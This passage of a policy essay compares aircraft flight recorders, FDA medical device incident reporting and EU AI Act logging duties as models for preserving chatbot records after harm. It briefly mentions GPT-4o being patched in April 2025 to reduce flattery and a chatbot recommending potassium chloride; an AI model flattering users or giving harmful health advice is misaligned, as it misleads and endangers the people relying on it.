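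Cruise also met with regulators the day after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video, but internet problems interfered and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal with federal prosecutors that let it avoid prosecution if it complied with the terms.

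Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Together the three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing permission to operate was much more serious. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

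## Aircraft flight recorders

Cruise's regulators depended on the company to show them its video, but after a serious airliner accident in the United States, the recordings normally go to a laboratory run by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not write aviation rules or fine airlines. On Sunday, September 6, 2026, an Amazon Air cargo plane overran a runway in Miami, and five people died. Rose (2026) reports in *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash* that the NTSB was releasing data from one of the recorders by Wednesday. *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder following Amazon cargo plane* (ABC News, 2026) reports no indication that the speed brakes or thrust reversers, which help a plane stop, had deployed. Dillon Angulo and the Benavides Leon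 family waited five and a half years for comparable data.

### What the recorders capture

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements from the plane's systems, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. A 2008 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations*, requires the two to be physically separate and calls for more reliable power supplies.

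The regulation on flight data, 14 CFR 121.344 (eCFR, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*), lists 91 measurements. A jet built after August 19, 2002, must record at least 88 of them, while one built in 1995 may need to record only 34. The list includes altitude, airspeed, the pilots' movements of the controls and the positions of the surfaces those controls move. Investigators can therefore tell whether the pilot never pulled up or the plane didn't respond. The list also includes the state of the autopilot and several warnings, which the federal minimum for car recorders leaves out.

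The recorder must run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the last 25 hours of data. It must also keep the documents needed to convert the raw values into units such as feet and degrees. According to the newspapers, OpenAI had no comparable document explaining all the fields in its chat logs.

The voice recorder's main microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the pilots. It picks up conversation, alarms and engine noise, and investigators can use the engine noise to work out how fast an engine was turning. The recorder runs whenever the plane has power, replacing the oldest sound with the newest.

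A flight data recorder keeps its memory in a protected module built to survive impact, fire, pressure and seawater, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. The recorder must also carry a device that helps searchers find it under water.

### Who takes the recorders

If an accident ends a flight and requires immediate notice to the NTSB, the airline must remove the flight data recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or FAA asks. The accident triggers this duty whether or not anyone is considering a lawsuit. The AI developer in Carol Whitmer's case had no such duty when she collapsed, because it did not yet have notice of a claim.

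Most countries follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that governs international flying. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and its investigator-in-charge must have unhampered access to the wreckage and recorders. The countries where the plane was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives to take part when the recorders are read, according to the *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) from ICAO, the UN aviation agency. If a court also claims the recorders, one of its officials can carry them to the laboratory to keep them in the court's custody.

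NTSB specialists listen to the cockpit audio in soundproofed rooms and write the transcript that the agency later publishes. When the NTSB doesn't take part in an investigation, the FAA may collect the recorder, which it returns to the owner or operator afterward.

### The missing sound from Alaska Airlines 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737-9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that investigators recovered about 68 hours of flight data, which covered the accident. The voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and the surviving audio began about an hour and 20 minutes after the panel came off.

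Alaska Airlines told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after securing the plane. The pilots didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late. Without the recording, the NTSB could not establish whether anything besides noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the interphone. The airline has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for saving the recording as well.

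In 2002, the NTSB urged the FAA to require airlines to switch off voice recorders after reportable events. The FAA only advised them to, and crews were still forgetting two decades later. NTSB investigators list 22 cases since October 2018 in which overwriting hurt an inquiry. Ten were runway incursions, in which a plane or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Planes often fly on after a near miss like that, so the recorder overwrites the evidence.

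Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel at the factory, and Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but nobody created one. None of the workers said they knew who had opened it. No flight recorder could have supplied the missing information, because the mistake happened before the plane's first flight.

### From two hours to 25

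On February 2, 2026, the FAA issued a rule requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on newly built aircraft. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) traces the rule to an incident in July 2017, when an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway in San Francisco and flew over two waiting planes. The recorder had recorded over the audio of the approach before the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. Europe has required them on large planes built since 2021.

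The American requirement for 25-hour cockpit voice recordings covers airliners built since May 16, 2025. It will extend to heavier planes with 29 or fewer seats built from February 2, 2027, and to lighter ones built from February 2, 2029, if they already need a voice recorder. A 2024 act of Congress requires existing airliners to have 25-hour recording by May 16, 2030, and this deadline applies without another FAA rule, according to the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

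The FAA estimates that installing a 25-hour recorder in a new plane costs at most $5,209 more than installing a two-hour one. Replacing the recorders in existing planes would cost more, about $25,000 per plane, or $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft the FAA counted. The NTSB counted only 13,500, which would lower the total to about $338 million.

Pilots' main objection was privacy. Their unions feared that longer recordings would lead to discipline, prosecution or lawsuits, and three individual commenters objected that crews would face scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their certificates, and that there were no reports of it misusing or leaking one. But it conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder it gets back, so its reply offers little reassurance to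 pilots who mainly worry about their employer.

### Investigation without blame

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, and their work must be separate from any court case that does. Desjardin (2020) explains in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* that the annex also requires an investigation authority independent of the aviation regulator.

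To encourage candor, the annex protects the most sensitive records. A country may not release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. ICAO calls this a balancing test. The test does not apply to data from the flight data recorder after an accident, because disclosing readings such as airspeed would not make people less willing to talk to investigators.

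Many countries have not fully enacted laws that keep cockpit recordings from the public and limit their use to accident investigation. Desjardin gives a worldwide implementation score of about 49% for these protections as of October 2020.

In the United States, Section 1114 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit recordings but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), a National Public Radio story carried by Michigan Public, traces the ban to a Delta crash in 1988. The pilots had joked about flight attendants' dating habits "so that we can get it on the recorder", and the released audio embarrassed them and the airline. The crash may explain why Congress rewrote the law in 1990, but the statute's notes date an earlier version to 1982.

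### What injured families can obtain

Section 1154 of the U.S. Code generally bars parties to a lawsuit from getting a cockpit recording through discovery. A judge can make an exception after listening to the recording privately, if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial and the recording itself is needed. The judge must then limit who hears the recording and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence.

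The same section bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a suit for damages. A passenger suing Boeing over the Alaska flight could read that the NTSB blamed the company's inadequate training and oversight, but could not show the jury that conclusion. Under the agency's regulations, the bar does not cover investigators' factual reports, which state what they found without naming a probable cause.

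Families can therefore obtain much of the evidence. The statute defines a "recorder" as a voice or video recorder, so its limits on discovery don't cover flight data. Anyone can get most of the records the NTSB collects on request, except trade secrets and other protected material. Trade secrets can still be disclosed in a lawsuit under a court order that keeps them confidential.

### Who pays for the secrecy

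ICAO argues that people will stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used against them. This is persuasive for witness statements, since a mechanic who fears a lawsuit can decline to explain what went wrong. It is less persuasive for cockpit recordings, because pilots have to talk to each other to fly the plane. Some pilots told the FAA that longer recordings would make crews censor themselves, which could cause mishaps. This may be true, but the FAA cites no measurement of it, and the Delta crew joked even though they knew about the recorder.

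Claimants are at a limited disadvantage. They usually have to pay their own experts to prove again what the NTSB has found, although they can use the published documents to see where to look. They also cannot take part in the investigation. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines assist as parties, but its regulations exclude anyone who represents claimants. In the Alaska case, Boeing's engineers carried out some of the analysis. An airline that gets its recorder back may also be able to listen to the recording, while the families suing it need a judge's permission to hear it.

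*Protection of all cockpit recordings*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, argues that the protection should extend to any recording made in a cockpit, whatever device made it. Families would lose more if it did, because the protection could then cover recordings unrelated to accident investigation.

Secrecy is also becoming harder to maintain. While investigating the 2025 crash of UPS flight 2976, which killed 15 people, the NTSB published spectrograms, images of the frequencies in a sound, to help identify a ringing noise in the cockpit. In May 2026 people used AI tools to turn the images back into approximate audio. One of them, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes. The NTSB took its public files on every investigation offline while it looked for similar images. It soon restored most of them, but for a time families couldn't read the files on their relatives'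 crashes, even if they had no interest in the audio.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a recorder that would save the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", which checks the robot's actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then use the record to discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. The proposal left open what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy.

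In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the box would continuously save what a robot sensed, the high-level decisions it made and the commands it sent to its motors. Like a plane's recorder, it would be rugged, time-stamp its records and overwrite the oldest. The paper also proposes a process for investigating accidents, which is at least as important because a log is of little use if nobody has the job of reading it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) then turned the idea into a draft open standard.

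*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) extends the idea of a flight recorder to AI systems in general, to help investigate near misses as well as accidents. The recorder would log the system's decisions, the operator's behavior and the effects of both. The catalogue acknowledges that designers would first have to decide which "ethical metrics" to collect.

The researchers have tested their approach on staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the body. Other volunteers investigated the mock accident by interviewing the people involved and comparing their accounts with the robot's log. The exercise was a sensible way to practise combining testimony with data. But nobody in it had money or a reputation at stake, so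 it could not test whether a company would hand over a log that made it look bad.

The original promise, to reveal exactly why a machine went wrong, suits a robot that checks its actions against written rules. A chatbot's answer comes from calculations on billions of numbers. Saving every calculation would take an enormous amount of storage and still might not explain why the chatbot recommended potassium chloride. A recorder for chatbots would be better suited to preserving the inputs, outputs and version, which an expert could use to test the system again.

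### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

After a plane crash, everyone knows which recording to save. OpenAI had more than 60 billion log records in May 2025, and a harmful answer can look like any other. Whitmer's lawyer first wrote in July about a conversation from April. The chat would take up far less space than 25 hours of cockpit sound, but a recorder that overwrote itself every 25 hours would have erased it weeks before anyone knew it mattered. Aviation has a milder form of this problem, as three of the runway incursions on the NTSB's list involved delayed notification.

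Privacy is also harder to protect in chat logs. Aviation can give claimants access to flight data while protecting the pilots' voices because it stores them separately. A chat log holds the machine's answers together with the user's questions, which may describe an illness or a marriage, and the answers make little sense without the questions. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, often at home, whereas a cockpit recorder captures a small crew at work. Scores and flags are easier to separate from the conversation, but the UPS spectrograms show that data derived from private speech can sometimes reveal it.

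Secrecy also protects different people in the two settings. Cockpit recording rules mainly shield pilots from the public and from people suing over a crash. When Whitmer asks for her own chat, the privacy at stake is mostly hers, and she wants the chat disclosed. The aviation rules are a better model for a case like Suzanne Adams's, in which her estate wants the chats of the man who killed her. A judge could read those chats privately and release only what a fair trial requires.

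Investigating a chatbot also differs because its software can change soon after it gives an answer. The NTSB could examine the Alaska plane's other exit panel, which nobody had opened since the factory. Investigators removed its bolts and found that lifting it still took more than 150 pounds of force, which helped explain how the faulty panel had stayed on for 154 flights. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is a preserved copy of the version that gave the answer. OpenAI replaced and then restored GPT-4o within about a week in April 2025, so a recorder would have to identify the exact version behind each reply. The list of 91 flight measurements has no entry for software version, because investigators get a plane's configuration from other records.

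The largest gap is that no independent agency like the NTSB routinely collects and analyzes a chatbot's logs after a death. The chatbot's developer is in effect the manufacturer, the airline and the laboratory that reads the recorder. Police, state attorneys general and private lawyers can demand records, but they are looking for someone to hold responsible, so the developer's employees have good reason to say little to them. If lawmakers copied aviation's secrecy without its investigators, claimants would lose access to records that no public body was reading on their behalf.

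## Medical device incident reports

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for medical devices. When a device may have hurt a patient, the manufacturer normally investigates its own product. A chatbot's developer also investigates itself, but even if nobody has threatened to sue, the device manufacturer has to write down its conclusion, keep the file and report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorizes devices for sale.

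### Who has to report, and when

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. It does not apply to doctors' offices, but doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

A manufacturer must report once it has information from any source that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Reportable events include those that result from poor design, bad labeling or a user's mistake.

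The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report an event to the FDA, starting when any of its employees learns of it. It has five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for such reports in writing. Hospitals have ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA.

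European deadlines are shorter. Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report most "serious incidents", a term the EU's AI Act also uses. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious public health threat. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents. Reporting through EUDAMED, the EU's shared device database, becomes mandatory once its incident module is operating, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

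### The file behind the report

An American manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause. It must report what it knows and what it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If information is still missing, the manufacturer must explain why and describe how it tried to get it.

The manufacturer must also keep an event file that includes its deliberations about whether it had to report, so there is a record even when it decides not to. The FDA can inspect and copy the file, and the manufacturer must keep it for two years from the event or for the device's expected life, whichever is longer, according to eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*.

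A two-year minimum retention period can be too short for a lawsuit. Ohio, for example, generally gives people two years to sue over an injury from a product, so a claimant who files near the deadline might not reach discovery until the retention period is over. She would then depend on the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

A report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and the manufacturer may deny that it is one. This protection encourages companies to report doubtful cases. Congress gave hospitals stronger protection. Parties to a private lawsuit generally cannot use a hospital's report as evidence unless the person who made it knew it was false. A similar bar applies to NTSB accident reports. The hospital rule does not cover manufacturers' reports, so a claimant can try to use those.

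### What the public can see

The FDA publishes device reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Before publishing a report, the agency removes trade secrets, private medical details and the names of people who reported voluntarily, and it is usually prohibited from identifying the hospital. However, a patient who requests a report is entitled to all the information in it about themselves.

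In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) and planned to move MAUDE's reports there by the end of May. By June, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) described AEMS as MAUDE's replacement. The FDA said it would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, but this will help only if manufacturers file on time.

### Late, missing and hidden reports

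Alexander Everhart of the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis and his colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *The BMJ*. They examined all the initial reports that manufacturers sent to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 3,028 manufacturers sent about 4.4 million reports, including 13,587 reports of deaths. The researchers measured how long manufacturers took to report an event to the FDA after learning of it.

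MedTech Dive reported that manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% later than that, and that the other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, put the number that missed the deadline at more than 1.2 million in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. That total includes the reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including about 400,000 that were more than six months late.

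Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. The researchers recommended more active enforcement. Because the late reports were so concentrated, the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

Unreported events are harder to count. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys of health professionals. About 45% of 4,881 respondents had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% of 5,373 respondents in a slightly different set of surveys had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and a nurse may not have reported an event because a colleague already had, but the gap is still too large to dismiss.

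Manufacturers submit more than 95% of MAUDE's reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Health facilities submit only about 0.5%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, although that understates their role because they send most injury reports through the manufacturer. The FDA therefore depends on companies to report problems with their own products. CEPR, a think tank that campaigns for tougher regulation, says in *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry* that Philips Respironics received thousands of reports about its breathing machines from 2010 to 2021, while parts inside them were breaking down and releasing toxic material into people's lungs.

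For decades the FDA kept many reports out of public view. Part 803 lets the agency grant exemptions, and under a program called alternative summary reporting it allowed some manufacturers to file quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that MAUDE had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into a database the public could not see. A surgeon who checked MAUDE could not have known how often the staplers failed. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the old reports, as reported in Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

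A new *BMJ* study, described in Kenner (2026), *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that the FDA nevertheless continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer recorded an adverse event "without identified device or use problem". In 38%, it chose "insufficient information" to describe the fault. The study also found that 11% of the reports wrongly indicated that they covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 other events out of the count. Summaries are a sensible way to report thousands of identical, well-understood faults, but these often didn't identify the fault.

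### Reports about AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, and 943 reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63%. The paper also attributes over 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but that can't be right if its table is correct, because the four most-reported types of device account for 82%.

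A high count doesn't mean a device is dangerous. One Dario user got a wrong reading after using expired test strips. A diligent company will also file more reports than a careless one. Both deaths in the data involved Dario users, but neither report indicated that the monitor was to blame. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone.

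The researchers also counted how often basic information was missing.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper gives the figure as 73%, but the counts printed beside it work out to 65%. For software, a missing date may be the most damaging gap, because an investigator then can't tell which version was running. The location matters too, since an AI system that works well at one hospital may do badly at another with different patients or equipment.

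The form has no fields for other useful information, such as the data the AI system received, its exact output or the patients whose data it was trained on. Manufacturers do not have to enter any of this. The codes for classifying faults are also broad. For reports from April to August 2026, openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 156,996 uses of a code for incorrect or imprecise results and 11,850 of "Computer Software Problem". Another 15,295 reports carried a code meaning that no suitable code was available. An engineer could not tell from any of these codes whether a model had learned the wrong pattern or received a corrupted image.

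A larger study from June 2026 suggests that most AI devices have no reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched MAUDE for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024 and found reports on only 52. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and the researchers found no MAUDE report for 29 of those 43. Some reports may have used a different product name, but someone searching MAUDE by the device's name would still have found no warning about most of the recalled devices.

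### One wrong heart scan

The HeartFlow Analysis uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. According to a copy of the FDA's summary on Innolitics, the hospital sends the scan to HeartFlow, which builds a 3D model of the arteries, simulates the flow and returns a report to the doctor. Human analysts help with the modeling. Advisers to NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, once questioned whether this made the results hard to reproduce. But a later review found that HeartFlow had quality checks.

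Babic and colleagues recount that a patient had the analysis on January 18, 2019, and got a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result was a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

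A manufacturer reports such an event on Form 3500A. It must fill in whatever it knows or can reasonably find out, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit*. Block A covers the patient's age, gender and weight. Block B covers the outcome, the date, relevant tests and a description of what happened, so the false negative and the later scan belong there.

Block D identifies the device, but several of its fields make sense only for hardware, such as the date a surgeon implanted the device and whether the hospital sent it back. HeartFlow's software ran on HeartFlow's own computers, so the hospital had nothing to send back. The block also includes the unique device identifier, a code that can indicate the software version. In the official register of these codes, AccessGUDID's *HeartFlow Analysis* entry lists "FFRct version 3", which may cover several smaller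 updates. Such updates are common in this field. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

Block E identifies the person who told the manufacturer about the incident, and Block G gives the date the manufacturer found out. In Block H, the manufacturer enters codes for how it evaluated the device and what it concluded, and describes any remedial action. It can also add a narrative, which HeartFlow could use to explain the analyst's mistake. The form doesn't require HeartFlow to attach the scan, the 3D model or the report it sent to the doctor.

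The patient could probably recognize the published entry from the product, the dates and the description. The entry would show that HeartFlow accepted the result was wrong and attributed the error to an analyst, which is far more than OpenAI has to tell a user about a bad answer. But the required fields would not show what the analyst did wrong, whether anyone checked the work or whether the same analyst had handled other patients' scans. The patient could ask the FDA for all the information about them in the report, but the FDA has only what HeartFlow sent, so the patient would need discovery to see the company's event file.

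Babic and colleagues argue that "injury" was the wrong category because the device did not cause the harm. That seems too narrow, because Part 803 covers injuries that result from user error, and the analyst was probably working for HeartFlow on a result that HeartFlow sold. The patient relied on that result regardless of who or what caused the error. The researchers are more convincing when they point out that outsiders have to accept a manufacturer's explanation without verifying it. They suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report.

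### Patterns and individual cases

Incident reports are most useful in large numbers. Most of the reports on bioMérieux's system describe it misidentifying a microbe, and many of these errors seem to come from gaps in its library of known microbes. A hospital that saw one error could easily have blamed a bad sample. Reports also seem somewhat useful as warnings. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 52 AI devices with a MAUDE report, or 27%, compared with about 3% of the rest. Part of that difference may be because recalls prompt people to report problems.

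The reports can't show how often a device fails, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use the device. The 275 reports about Dario might come from thousands of readings or from millions.

Some AI failures also can't be detected from a report about one patient. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The system is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because an 80% chance allows for one healthy patient in five. The error becomes clear only when someone compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group. Babic and colleagues therefore propose quarterly updates from manufacturers on how their AI devices perform and any changes in how hospitals use them.

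In a lawsuit, reports about other patients can help prove what the manufacturer knew. A company that told the FDA about a fault in March can hardly deny knowing about it when the fault injured someone in June. On the defense side, Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* warns that the FDA's new adverse event platform also gives plaintiffs' experts a new tool.

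Medical device incident reports are weak evidence of what happened to the claimant. Manufacturers must report an event even if they only suspect that the device caused or contributed to harm, and often nobody has examined the device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million events from 2015 to 2019 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports. Even the report on the claimant's own incident may contain little more than her complaint and the company's reply.

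Part 803 generally would not cover Carol Whitmer's chatbot unless its developer had marketed it for diagnosis or treatment. If it did apply, her cardiac arrest would count as a serious injury, and a call from her hospital in May would have started the 30-day reporting period. The developer would have had to investigate while the April conversation still existed. But if the developer had first heard of the injury from her lawyer's letter, which arrived on July 14, it would have had to open a file after it had already erased the conversation.

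## Monitoring and incident duties in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers AI in almost every industry. It imposes many of the same duties that medical device manufacturers have, such as keeping records, monitoring products after release and reporting injuries by a deadline. But most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that excludes most consumer chatbots. Companies that develop the large models behind chatbots have lighter duties.

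By July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California enacted a reporting law that September, and New York's governor signed one in December.

### From the log to the incident report

The Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use. Suppose an ambulance service in Portugal uses an AI system for this, and the system gives low priority to a man with chest pain, who dies before help arrives. The Act calls the ambulance service a "deployer", meaning an organization that uses an AI system in its work.

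Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people spot risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Developers of other systems must decide what to record. A cautious developer would save the details of the call and the priority the system gave it, while another might save little more than the time and an error code. The American rule on flight recorders leaves much less choice because it lists 91 measurements.

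Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. If the developer lost its log of the call, the dead man's family might still find a copy at the ambulance service. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no second log from a deployer to fall back on, because the Act does not count private use as deployment.

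Under Article 18, the developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation identifies the version and includes dated test reports. If a family first contacted the developer two years after the death, the developer might therefore still have the test results but have lawfully deleted the record of the call.

Keeping logs for six months is still far better than keeping them for 30 days. A log of Whitmer's April conversation would have lasted until October, well after her lawyer's letter of July 14. However, Article 12 doesn't clearly require the log to include the text of the conversation.

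Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to conduct post-market monitoring by collecting and analyzing data on how a system performs for as long as people use it. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. A developer that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

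The developer must then investigate. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, the developer must first tell the authorities what it plans to do. After that it may alter the system, and Article 73 doesn't require it to keep a copy of the old version.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers urgent repairs. If a rule had made OpenAI wait before editing GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the flattery in April 2025, more people would have used the faulty version. Saving a copy before making the change would preserve the evidence and still allow a quick repair.

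The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national product safety regulator) in the country where the incident happened. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission, which enforces parts of the Act. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the dead man's family that a report exists.

### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

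| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5) | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers, including incident reports (Article 55) | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027, for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | August 2, 2026, but probably with no practical effect yet |
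| Logging, documentation and retention (Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26) for listed uses such as hiring and emergency calls | December 2, 2027 |
| The same four articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act but left Articles 72 and 73 on their original date. The postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so until those rules apply, a developer can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor and no incident to report. That seems the most natural reading, although the Omnibus doesn't make it explicit.

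Official guidance could settle the question. The Act gave the Commission until August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had not published a final version by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus gives the Commission until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for developers.

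If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly. If the Portuguese ambulance service is a public body and uses a system released in November 2027, the logging rules might not apply to that system for almost three years.

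Whether a software system loses its exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Developers can update a model repeatedly under one name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a regulator would need the developer's version records to tell whether such a change had occurred.

### Why most chatbots are not high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include hiring, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Conversation, companionship and everyday questions about health are not on the list. Answering Whitmer's question about salt would not make a chatbot high-risk, though it could become high-risk if a company adapted it to screen job applicants.

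The category depends largely on what the developer intends the system to be used for, including the uses described in its instructions and advertising. OpenAI's statement in the Nelson case that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care therefore also helps keep the product outside the rules for medical AI. Even if a chatbot did count as a medical device, Article 73 would require reports only of violations of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules already cover injuries.

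Classifying systems by purpose works well for tools that do one job but poorly for chatbots, because people use chatbots for whatever they like and developers can predict many of the dangerous uses. Still, making every chatbot high-risk could mean storing the private and mostly harmless conversations of hundreds of millions of people for at least six months, which is a serious argument for leaving chatbots out. A narrower rule could require longer retention only after a sign of injury, but the Act has no such rule.

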